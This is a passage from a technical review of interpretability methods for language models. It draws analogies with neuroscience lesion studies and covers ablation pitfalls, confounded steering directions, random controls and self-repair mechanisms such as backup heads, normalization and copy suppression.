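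Practice can't explain the recovery in the birds with lesions on both sides, because they didn't sing until their songs were nearly normal again. The rats had no practice between surgery and testing either. Otchy and colleagues suggest that neurons in HVC adjusted their own excitability to make up for the lost input, a process called homeostatic regulation. They simulated HVC as a chain of neurons that fire one after another. Without input from Nif, activity moved more slowly along the chain and often died out before the end. When each neuron could gradually lower its firing threshold, the chain worked again. The birds' songs also slowed and broke off early after the lesion, then recovered, which fits the model, though the researchers could not rule out other mechanisms.

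### Permissive and instructive areas

Otchy and colleagues call a brain area permissive for a behavior if the behavior fails when the area suddenly goes silent, even though the area supplies no essential information for it. An instructive area supplies such information or carries out a computation that the rest of the system can't. Nif appears to be permissive for singing a song the bird already knows. It may well be instructive for learning a song, since it passes on what a young bird hears.

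However, recovery after a lesion doesn't establish that the missing area was permissive. In *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022) point out that other circuits may take over the work of an instructive area, or that the animal may learn to solve the task with different cues. They also note that permanent lesions can overstate an area's role by cutting nerve fibers that pass through it, damaging the blood supply or causing connected areas to degenerate. In *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations*, Wolff and Ölveczky (2018) add that such experiments are hard to interpret when a function is distributed over a large network. This is likely to be a problem in language models too.

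In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity manipulations*, Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025) proposed separating the two roles by silencing an area in three stages. They silence it on some trials only, then throughout every session for several days, and then on some trials again. If the area is permissive, downstream areas should adjust during the second stage, so that silencing it in the third has little effect. If it is instructive and the animal has only been relying on a substitute, the deficit should return in the third stage.

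Researchers tested the primary visual cortex (V1) of 13 mice trained to lick when they saw a faint pattern. Silencing V1 on a third of trials severely impaired detection. The researchers then silenced it throughout each daily session of about an hour, and after six days the mice detected patterns about as well as they did with V1 working. According to the paper's text, most of this recovery happened on the first day, but the p-values in the figure caption are inconsistent with that. When the researchers went back to silencing V1 on a third of trials, the deficit returned on the first day.

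Quintana and colleagues conclude that the mice get information from V1 by default in this task and use another route only when V1 is unavailable for long enough. Alternatively, downstream areas may have adjusted to the loss of V1 and then adjusted back whenever it returned between sessions. If so, the mice should have started each session badly, and they did not. The timing also counts against this, because the finches' HVC needed hours to days to recover. But the light reduced V1's firing by only about three-quarters, so the mice may have learned to make better use of the activity that remained.

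### A steered model is always in the acute condition

A steered model with frozen weights stays in the condition of the finches just after the injection, because its later layers were trained on a residual stream that included the missing contribution and can't readjust to its absence. Testing the model on more prompts measures the acute effect more precisely, but it can't measure the chronic effect.

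The closest equivalent of a chronic lesion is fine-tuning the model with the intervention in place. The researcher keeps the direction deleted or the head ablated while training the remaining weights, then tests the behavior again. If the behavior returns after brief training on text that contains no examples of it, the missing part may have been permissive.

The comparison with brains holds only in part. HVC recovered without practice, whereas fine-tuning is a kind of practice, because it changes the weights to reduce errors on particular text. If that text includes flattering answers, a return of sycophancy shows only that the model can learn to flatter. Training on general text would match homeostatic regulation more closely if it changed only a few parameters that can store little new knowledge, such as the scaling factors in the normalization steps. The intact model would need the same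 training as a control, since the training alone could change how often it flatters.

The third stage of Quintana and colleagues' method also does not carry over directly. The mice quickly went back to relying on V1 once it was working between trials. A fine-tuned model keeps its new weights when the researcher lifts the intervention, so it would need another round of training with the part restored before a second acute test would be informative.

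Comparing mean ablation with zero ablation can identify one kind of permissive role without any training. An attention head's average output can act like the excitation that HVC receives from Nif, a steady input that the rest of the system relies on. Zero ablation removes this input, while mean ablation keeps it. If zeroing a head ruins a behavior but mean ablation barely affects it, the head is probably permissive for that behavior, at least on inputs like those used to compute the average.

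### Activations outside the usual range

Zeroing a head can hurt a model's performance in ways that have little to do with the information the head carries, because later layers may receive a combination of activations that never occurred in training. This is one form of what Li and Janson call spoofing.

They also show why any damage beyond that of the best constant replacement can't be due to missing information. Let g(a) be the model's average loss when the same value a replaces a component's output on every input, and let a* be the value that makes this loss smallest. Now suppose that a researcher instead draws the replacement A at random, independently of the current input, as in resample ablation. The average loss is then E[g(A)], the average of g over all the values A can take, and

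E[g(A)] ≥ g(a*)

because no value of g is smaller than g(a*). Neither A nor a* contains any information about the current input, so both delete everything the component had to say about it. Any difference between the two losses must come from what the replacement adds. The same argument covers zero and mean ablation, which also use a constant.

The choice of replacement also changes which components look important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from a more careful method, which gives a component the output it would have had on the same sentence with different names. The correlation was 0.907 for the best constant, 0.825 for mean ablation, and only 0.590 for zero ablation. A researcher who used zero ablation to choose which heads to study would have picked a noticeably different set than one who used the more careful method.

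Steering can also push activations outside their normal range, either by setting a normally large coordinate to zero or by adding too large a vector.

### Directions that carry correlated content

A direction can also be wrong from the start if the data used to find it mixed the behavior with something else. Neurologists have a similar problem when they use strokes to find out which brain area a function depends on. They commonly divide brain scans into small volumes called voxels and test, for each voxel separately, whether patients with damage there are more likely to have the deficit. These separate tests are less reliable because strokes follow the blood vessels, so some voxels tend to be damaged together.

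Suppose damage to any part of area A causes a deficit and area B is irrelevant. Three patients have strokes that each destroy a different third of A, but because of how the blood vessels run, all three strokes also destroy the same spot in B. Every patient with the deficit has damage at that spot, while each part of A is damaged in only one patient, so the voxel-by-voxel test finds the strongest association in B.

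In *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014) measured this error. Using scans of 581 stroke patients, they simulated deficits with known locations. For each of 90,469 voxels, they labeled a patient as impaired if the stroke had hit that voxel, ran the standard test and compared the location it gave with the true one. The two were 15.7 millimeters apart on average, enough to place a function in the wrong lobe. The errors followed the branches of the blood vessels, so adding patients or repeating the study would reproduce them.

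They then simulated a deficit that followed damage to either of two separate areas, each of which researchers had proposed as the site of visuospatial neglect. The standard test placed the function between them, in the superior temporal gyrus, where an earlier study of real patients had located neglect. That study could therefore have produced its result even if the superior temporal gyrus played no part in neglect, though the simulation doesn't prove that the study was wrong.

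The two sets of prompts or answers used to compute a steering direction can differ in more than the target trait, much as a stroke can damage several regions supplied by the same blood vessel. Flattering answers, for example, may also be warmer than honest ones. Suppose the first coordinate of the residual stream tracks sycophancy, the second tracks warmth, and the difference between the two sets' averages is (1, 0.8). Deleting this direction from an honest but warm answer with activation (0, 1) changes the activation to about (−0.49, 0.61). This removes 39 percent of the warmth from an answer that contained no flattery, and pushes the sycophancy coordinate below zero. If the model then sounds curt, that is an off-target effect of how the researcher collected the data.

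As with strokes, more data of the same kind doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the same mixture. Mah and colleagues did better with a statistical model that used all the voxels at once. In their simulations the model identified both critical areas, but they warn that such models need hundreds or thousands of patients and may fail when more areas are involved. Such models also can't help if an irrelevant voxel happens to predict the deficit better than any pattern does. Steering researchers can write their own examples, which gives them an easier remedy, but only for confounds they have thought of. If they include warm honest answers and cold flattering ones in equal numbers, for example, warmth largely cancels out of the difference.

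### Edits that act through an idle pathway

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), the problem is different again. An edit along a direction can control the output even though the intact model doesn't use that direction to produce it. The paper demonstrates this with a tiny network that copies a number x to its output. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is

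y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The signal travels through h₃. The unit h₁ also holds x, but it has no connection to the output. The unit h₂ has a strong connection to the output but is always 0, so it is idle. Now take the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines h₁ and h₂ and leaves out h₃. Suppose that the input is 1 and a researcher copies in values from a run on the input 5:

| Intervention | Hidden units | Output |
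|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Copy h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Copy h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Copy h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Copy the part along v | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Delete the part along v | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 0 |

Copying along v works as well as copying h₃, even though copying h₁ or h₂ alone has no effect. The two inputs differ in h₁, and copying along v transfers part of that difference into h₂, which can affect the output. The last row shows directional ablation on the same network. The output falls to 0 because the edit makes h₂ cancel the signal that h₃ still holds, so it would be wrong to infer from the deficit that v carried the signal.

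Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2, using the same name-completion task as Li and Janson. They searched a middle MLP block for a direction that would make the model prefer the wrong name when they copied in values from a sentence with the names in the opposite order. On new sentences, copying along this direction removed 46.7 percent of the model's preference for the right name. But an MLP block has many more neurons than outputs, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its neuron activity have no effect on anything downstream. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the effect fell to 13.5 percent. When they copied in the activity of the whole block, the model became slightly more confident in the right name. They could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones, which suggests that such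 a search can succeed whether or not the block has learned anything relevant.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" for this. They argue that activity in a real network will usually vary along some disconnected dimensions, so a good direction can lose much of its effect when a researcher removes its disconnected part. For example, they calculate that copying along what is left of h₃ in the tiny network after this removal changes the output from 1 to 1.8, not to 5.

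That calculation uses a shortened direction with length less than 1. If we rescale it to length 1, as the formula for copying along a direction requires, the output is 5 and h₃ passes the test. But v also passes, because the two directions are identical once we remove the disconnected parts. The test therefore can't distinguish the genuine direction from the misleading one in this network, which supports the doubts raised in the reply about the test, though for a different reason.

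In their reply, Wu and colleagues also object that the edit in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, so an edit to one of them that removes nearly half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. In a second experiment, on recalling facts, Makelov and colleagues had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction probably wouldn't work for any other pair.

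Copying the whole MLP block had no effect, and this result is harder to dismiss. If the block normally passed information about which name came first to later layers, replacing all of its activity should have had at least some of the effect of replacing one direction within it. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the block could contain two signals that normally cancel, and that the edit could disturb only one of them. Even then, the edit's effect would overstate what the block contributes in normal use.

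The residual stream seems to be less prone to this problem, because everything that earlier layers contribute at a position has to pass through it. Copying the stream's activity along the direction that Makelov and colleagues found there removed 140.7 percent of the model's preference for the correct name, so the model favored the wrong name on average. Copying it without the part of the direction that the name-copying heads can't read still removed 127.5 percent, and copying the whole stream removed 123.6 percent. The three results are similar, as expected if the model uses the direction. Researchers who steer inside an MLP block can run the same comparison by replacing the activity of the whole block.

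### Matched random controls

A researcher can't check for every possible off-target effect, but can estimate their combined size with a matched random control. This control applies the same intervention to randomly chosen components or directions, equal in number and size to the targeted ones.

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) gives an example from Gemma-2-2B. Birardi and Paulo used an attribution graph, a map of how features inside the model influence one another and the output, and grouped the features by the concepts they respond to, such as Texas or Austin. They then tried to make the model answer as if the question were about something else, by reversing the features for the original concepts and strongly amplifying those for the new ones. For example, they tried to make it give the capital of California when asked for the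 capital of the state containing Dallas.

For each attempt they ran three random controls, with the same number of features in each layer as the chosen set. They drew these features from outside all the relevant concept groups. They recorded how often the original answer disappeared and how often the new answer took its place:

| Topic | Original answer gone, chosen features | Original answer gone, random features | New answer given, chosen features | New answer given, random features |
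|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 92.8% | 83.4% | 31.4% | 4.6% |
| Authors of books | 64.4% | 88.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Company founders | 64.4% | 87.4% | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Painters | 37.8% | 74.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

The features chosen for US capitals suppressed the original answer in 92.8 percent of cases, but random features did so in 83.4 percent. Without that control, the first figure would look like excellent evidence that the researchers had found the features for US capitals. For the other three topics, random features suppressed the original answer more often than the chosen features did. Only the rate of new answers consistently favored the chosen features.

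Birardi and Paulo explain that any large enough set of ablated features will cover the circuit behind the original answer. This explanation fits poorly with their controls, which excluded the features grouped under the relevant concepts. The controls also amplified random features twentyfold, which alone may be enough to suppress the right answer. The experiment therefore shows that ablation and amplification together suppress the answer easily, but it doesn't show how easily ablation alone would.

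Matching the number of features may not be enough either, since some features influence the output much more than others. Birardi and Paulo therefore ran a second control, in which they added the most influential features, regardless of concept, until their total influence equaled that of the chosen set. When the researchers adjusted the strength for each attempt, these features produced the new capital in 4.2 percent of the US cases. The chosen features produced it in 72.8 percent when the researchers also selected the best combination of concept groups for each attempt. That extra selection helped the chosen features, but it is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

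When a researcher adds or subtracts a steering vector, a simple control is a random vector of the same length. For directional ablation, a random direction is too weak a control. In a residual stream with 768 dimensions, it typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.03 with any given activation, so deleting it removes almost nothing, and nearly any chosen direction would look special by comparison. A fairer control deletes random directions along which the activations are about as large as they are along the chosen one. The researcher should also test many of these. If the chosen direction reduces sycophancy more than all of 99 random ones, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 100.

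Comparing against random directions can't reveal every error. The direction that mixed sycophancy with warmth would probably have a larger effect than all 99 random directions, because sycophancy and warmth both affect how the model talks to users. The right control is a direction for warmth alone, applied at the same strength. Because steering can easily suppress an answer, the researcher should count both how often the steered model stops flattering users and how often it correctly tells them they are wrong.

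## Self-repair in language models

Self-repair makes a component look less important than it is, which is the opposite of the error caused by off-target effects. When a researcher ablates one component, later components apply their usual computation to an input that now lacks the ablated part, so their outputs change. These changes can make up part of the loss before the model finishes predicting the next token, in which case the output falls by less than the component was contributing.

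It is less obvious why those changes often offset the loss, since they could just as easily add to it. Researchers first noticed this effect in a small model that was completing sentences with a name.

### Backup heads in the indirect-object task

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, does the name-completion task that Li and Janson later used. The model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. They scored it by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and the right name scored higher in 99.3 percent of them.

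They traced the computation backward from the output and found a circuit of 26 heads that works in roughly three steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice.
2. Other heads use this to turn the attention of later heads away from "John".
3. Three "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Two other heads, the "negative name movers", do the opposite of the third step by lowering the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

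To check that they had found every name mover, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. The task should have become nearly impossible, but the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. Other heads now had a large direct effect on the answer, and the researchers called the top eight "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of these behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied them, and the other two mostly followed the subject of the sentence. The researchers defined the group by what its heads do after the knockout, so the name "backup" doesn't explain how they come to do it.

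Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that zeroes random activations so that a network learns not to rely on any one of them. Training this way would partly prepare a model for the loss of an attention head.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that had been trained without dropout, so compensation does not require dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of an entire attention layer with its output on each of 15 other prompts, and compared the direct effect of every later layer before and after the replacement.

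In McGrath and colleagues' examples, when they ablated the attention heads in layer 18, those in layer 20 began to contribute more to the right answer. They named this after the Hydra, the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Some late MLP layers also normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, which the researchers call erasure. These layers lowered it less when the attention layers gave that answer less support.

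At the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The response was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the size of the removed direct effect explained 92 percent of the variance in the later layers' response, though this is not the share of the damage they repaired. Almost all of the response at that layer came from MLPs erasing less, so the most predictable case of the Hydra effect involved hardly any new heads.

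McGrath and colleagues used two toy networks to show how different these changes are. In both, the output is y = x + f, where x is a component that normally equals the input u, and f is a later component that reacts to it. With an input of 1, the results are:

| Toy network | Intact output | Output after deleting x |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure: f = −x | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Backup: f = 0 if x = u, otherwise f = u | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

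Deleting x doesn't change the output of either network. In the backup network, another component takes over x's function. In the erasure network, x had no effect on the output even before the deletion, because the later component cancelled it. A researcher who measures only the change in output can't tell the two networks apart.

### An equation for self-repair

Both of these studies covered narrow tasks. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in ordinary text and ablated one attention head at a time. They defined self-repair as

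self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If nothing downstream reacts, the two changes are equal and self-repair is zero.

An attention head might have a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit. Ablating the head by replacing its output with output from unrelated text brings this effect close to zero, so the change in direct effect (ΔDE) is about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the rest of the model has made up 60 percent of the loss. If the logit falls by 0.7 instead, self-repair is −0.2. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, because later components do worse without the head.

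The equation includes any offset as repair, whatever causes it. In the erasure network above, deleting x removes a direct effect of 1 but leaves the output unchanged, so self-repair is 1 even though the deletion did no damage.

Rushing and Nanda ran text from The Pile, a large training dataset, through Pythia-1B and several other models, using a million tokens for most models. They found self-repair in many heads, especially in later layers, but it was usually incomplete. It also varied widely between tokens. On some tokens the model repaired almost nothing, and on others it overcompensated, so that ablating a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect on a token had no clear relation to how much ablation changed the logit. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

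Researchers looking for a circuit mostly need to know which heads matter, and a few heads usually matter far more than the rest. Partial repair seldom hides those few, though it can change whether researchers count a borderline head as part of the circuit.

### Repair through normalization

Some self-repair requires no reaction from any head or neuron, because the final normalization scales up whatever an ablation leaves behind. Its divisor, S, is proportional to the length of the residual stream. A head that supports the right answer usually points in much the same direction as the rest of the stream, so ablating it gives a smaller divisor, S′. If only the final normalization comes after the head, then

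Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect of 0.5 disappears, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so self-repair is 0.29. The 2 percent change in scale makes up more than half of the loss because it applies to the whole logit, not just to the head's share. It also multiplies every other token's logit by the same factor, so it can't restore information the head carried.

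Rushing and Nanda checked this with a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where no other component can react. They looked at the 2 percent of tokens on which the head had the largest direct effect. The ratio S/S′ was above 1 on 91 percent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, 99 percent when they replaced it with its average output, and 100 percent when they replaced it with zero. For another head in that layer, replacing the output with zero could raise the correct logit even where the head had been increasing it.

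"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" estimates that when a head is ablated, normalization restores around 30 percent of its direct effect, averaged over many layers. In places the paper describes this as 30 percent of self-repair, which is a different quantity. It caps the figure between 0 and 100 percent on each token because the uncapped ratios were often extreme, and it treats the result as a rough indication.

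### Components that stop opposing

Erasure accounts for another part of self-repair. Suppose an early component adds x to the correct logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. The early component's direct effect is x, but together the two add only 0.3x. Deleting the early component also stops the later one from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3x and the equation gives 0.7x of self-repair.

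In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) had already found that one of the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, head 7 of layer 10 (counting from zero), works this way. When earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers that word's logit, which reduces naive copying. If a researcher ablates the component doing the copying, the head has nothing left to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 percent of the self-repair in one narrow task to this mechanism.

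Rushing and Nanda found the same pattern in individual neurons. After ablating a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M, they picked out the neuron that repaired the most on each token. In the intact model, this neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit, and after the ablation it lowered it less. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most helpful neuron restored at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. But no neuron in the Pythia layer was in the top ten for repair on more than 16 percent of the tokens they examined, so a researcher can't find the opposing neurons once and switch them off for every prompt.

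### Ablation as a dose

Deleting a component gives only two measurements, one with it and one without it. These can't show whether a later unit switched on after the deletion or responds in proportion to how much the component is disturbed. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore disturbed a component in steps.

Researchers asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B whether factual statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, they found a "core" of one or two MLP neurons that accounted for 52.7 to 56.6 percent of the effect on the verdict.

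Let a(x) be a core neuron's activation on a statement and a(x′) its activation on the partner. The midpoint of the two is m, and the contrast is Δ = a(x′) − a(x). Ahmad and colleagues set the neuron to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

where λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value. At λ = 0 it sits at the midpoint and no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at λ = −1 it has the value that belongs to the partner. For a neuron that is normally 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, m is 2 and Δ is −2, so on the true statement the formula becomes a(λ) = 2 + λ.

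At each dose they measured what later units contributed to the verdict. They gave a unit the value it would have had on the partner statement, with the partner's core disturbed by the same dose, and recorded how much of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts disappeared. They had chosen the units from the model's weights alone, because their output promoted or suppressed words related to truth and falsity. Of these units, 81 came after the core. For most of them the contribution E followed a straight line:

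E(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is what the unit contributes when the core is neutral, so the signal behind it must reach the unit by routes other than the core. The slope γ is the unit's response to the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a positive slope a relay, since it passes the signal on, while a unit with a negative slope is a counterweight that works against the signal.

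Suppose a unit has own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5:

| Dose | Calculation | Contribution to the right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 (intact) | 0.5 − 1.5 | −1.0 |
| λ = 0 (core neutral) | 0.5 + 0 | 0.5 |
| λ = −1 (core reversed) | 0.5 + 1.5 | 2.0 |

Between the first two rows, the unit switches from opposing the right verdict to supporting it, although neither own nor γ changes. The unit was already responding to the core's signal at a rate of −1.5, which hid the 0.5 it was getting from elsewhere. A researcher who compared only these two rows would probably conclude, wrongly, that the model had recruited the unit to replace the core.

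### How well the line fits

Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13 units, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed statistical significance. The proportion of counterweights may differ in units chosen another way.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained between 65 and 91 percent of the variance at the two test doses, depending on the model. To get this result, they had to give each unit one value of "own" for true statements and another for false ones. With a single value per unit, the predictions for Mistral were less accurate than each unit's average.

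The test shows that the response is smooth, but a straight line was not the best predictor of the new measurements. Interpolating between neighboring measurements predicted them better, and a parabola did better still, although its curvature was small. The measurements are also averages over roughly 500 pairs of statements per model, so they could rise smoothly even if a unit switched on abruptly at a different dose for each pair. Results for single pairs would be better evidence against switching.

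The linear relationship holds only between λ = 1 and λ = −1. Beyond that the response levels off, as one might expect once the core's activation is outside its normal range. Ahmad and colleagues' most striking examples come from well outside this range. One Gemma neuron went from −2.1 in the intact model to +3.9, but only at λ = −7. Of the 53 units for which they compared the predicted and measured points of zero contribution, 32 crossed zero only after the core was fully reversed. Many counterweights therefore still opposed the right verdict when the core was neutral, though less strongly.

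The weights partly predict how steep the slope is. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction that the core writes to the residual stream with the directions that each unit reads from it. Slopes tended to be steeper when the match was closer, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. This suggests that the response is built into the network and not created by the intervention. But the match doesn't predict the slope's sign, and it predicts a unit's overall effect in the intact model about as well as it predicts steepness.

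Normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the change in the three neurons Ahmad and colleagues checked, one each from Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Rescaling also can't turn opposition into support, because it multiplies by a positive number. The low figure is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's much larger estimate, because deleting a component tends to shorten the residual stream, while swapping in another value need not. Ahmad and colleagues do not extend their result to deletions.

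### Which dose an ablation delivers

Any replacement value v corresponds to some dose:

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

For the neuron that is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, zero ablation gives λ = −2 on the true statement. This is beyond the value for the false partner, so the ablation inserts strong evidence for "false" as well as removing the neuron's evidence for "true". On the false statement, zero ablation gives λ = +2, which strengthens the correct verdict. Replacing the activation with its average, 2, gives λ = 0 on both statements. Replacing it with the value from another true statement might give λ = 1, in which case the ablation has done nothing.

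This quantifies the spoofing that Li and Janson described, and it may explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found. Drawing replacements at random gives a different dose each time. Even mean ablation is neutral only on average, because the dose becomes very large when a pair's contrast is small. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, its magnitude reached 5.1.

### Are the backup heads counterweights?

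Ahmad and colleagues also tested their law on the indirect-object circuit. They disturbed two of the three name movers in GPT-2 small and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. The copy-suppression head had the steepest slope, −0.89, which was seven times the size of the next. Of the remaining three heads, two barely responded. The third, the other negative name mover, had a curved response that became nearly straight once they controlled the copy-suppression head as well.

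They conclude that the well-known backup effect is the release of a coupling that was already active. This fits the copy-suppression head closely. It is less convincing for the heads that Wang and colleagues called backups, because a head with a negative slope doesn't necessarily oppose the answer. One Mistral unit had own = 0.302 and γ = −0.083, so it contributed about 0.22 to the right verdict in the intact model and 0.30 with the core neutral. It counts as a counterweight, but it supported the right verdict in both cases. A head with own = 1 and γ = −1 would contribute nothing in the intact model and 1 with the core neutral, which is what most people mean by a dormant backup.

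The disagreement is therefore partly about words. It is more useful to ask whether a later unit produces the answer itself or only stops suppressing it. The distinction matters to someone trying to remove a behavior such as sycophancy. If later units produce flattery themselves, the model has another route to it, but if they only suppress it less, the remaining flattery must come from somewhere else.

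Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found evidence that some heads do supply the answer. They measured the effect of ablating each head in GPT-2 small, with the three name movers in place and then without them, and ranked the heads by how much that effect grew. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best score based on the intact model alone. A head that merely stopped opposing the answer would have a smaller effect after the name movers were removed, so it would rank low. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the top-ranked heads at their original outputs, the model did much worse, which confirms that the change in those heads' outputs was protecting the answer.

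### How much each mechanism contributes

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided self-repair on the same task into three sources: reduced suppression from copy-suppression heads, extra support from all other heads and MLPs, and the effect of normalization. Subtracting these from the direct effect of the ablated heads gives the loss in the output.

After the ten most important name-copying heads in GPT-2 XL were ablated, the rest of the model made up 0.97 logits. Weaker copy suppression accounted for 0.32 and the other components for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization. No single mechanism explains two-thirds of the repair. Some of the 0.51 may also come from weaker suppression, since the copy-suppression category doesn't include every component that lowers the answer's logit.

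The mixture changed from one model to another. Gupta and colleagues ablated enough heads in each of six Pythia models to remove a direct effect of roughly 0.8 logits. Here are three of them, with all figures in logits:

| | 410 million parameters | 1 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect removed | 0.797 | 0.795 | 0.851 |
| Suppression released | 0.583 | −0.045 | 0.076 |
| Support from other heads | 0.171 | 1.106 | 0.071 |
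| Support from MLPs | −0.010 | −0.085 | 0.073 |
| Normalization | 0.120 | 0.045 | 0.049 |
| Loss in the output | −0.067 | −0.226 | 0.581 |

The two smaller models slightly overcompensated, so the right name ended up further ahead than before. The smallest did so mainly by suppressing that name less, and the 1-billion-parameter model by drawing more support from other heads, mostly one. The 12-billion-parameter model made up only about a third of the loss. Results from small models may therefore overstate self-repair in larger ones, although this is one task and the largest model tested is small by current standards.

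The sources of self-repair also depend on one another. In the 1-billion model, holding the main responding head at its original output lowered the output by only 0.10 logits. Holding the copy-suppression heads as well turned the gain of 0.226 into a loss of 0.815, about as much as the ablation had removed. The copy-suppression heads had probably seemed inactive because the first head was restoring the answer they suppress. When that head was held fixed, they suppressed the answer less, so the output barely changed.

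Gupta and colleagues then removed the name-copying heads' output only from the input of selected later heads, leaving it available to the rest of the model. The copy-suppression heads again suppressed less, but the backup heads hardly changed. The backup heads seem to respond to something that changes elsewhere in the model when the name-copying heads are removed. This suggests that the two groups' reactions have different causes, which is consistent with Ahmad and colleagues' law because its slope includes indirect influences.

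### Repair as unfinished work

Rushing and Nanda proposed another explanation for self-repair, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds an estimate of the answer, and many layers act to reduce whatever error remains in it. An early head that copies the name also leaves a signal that the name has been copied. If a researcher ablates that head, the signal is missing and a later head copies the name instead. The later head would normally do the same work in other sentences, so it is not just a backup.

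Some of their evidence fits this hypothesis well. The backup heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text, and they also start copying names if they receive the residual stream from before the name movers acted. In another experiment, Rushing and Nanda added a head's own output to its input. Some heads then contributed less, in proportion to the amount added, as though the work were already done, but other heads contributed more. The heads that perform basic steps, such as attending to the previous word, also don't seem to have replacements, so the hypothesis probably covers only some of what a model does.

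Gong and colleagues' results count against the simplest version of this explanation, in which later heads respond to any error of a given size. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 whose removal did damage closest to that of removing the name movers. Removing these sets didn't bring out the backup heads, which ranked slightly worse than chance. Later heads could still respond to a particular missing step, since the random removals may have damaged the answer without leaving out a step that the backup heads can complete.

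### What steering at increasing strength would show

Steering makes it possible to test these explanations, because its strength is adjustable. Take the neuron from the dose example again. Subtracting α from its activation on the true statement changes the dose from 1 to 1 − α. Now compare a counterweight with a slope of −1.5 and a backup that stays off until the signal has nearly gone, then adds a fixed 1.5. The table gives the change in each one's contribution from the intact model:

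| α | λ | Counterweight | Backup with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | 1.5 |

The counterweight and the backup produce the same behavior at α = 0 and α = 1, so comparing only the intact model with a neutral ablation can't distinguish them. They differ most clearly at α = 0.5. With a counterweight, the behavior declines steadily from the start, but less steeply than the direct effect predicts. With a backup, it first declines at the predicted rate, then partly recovers when the backup switches on.

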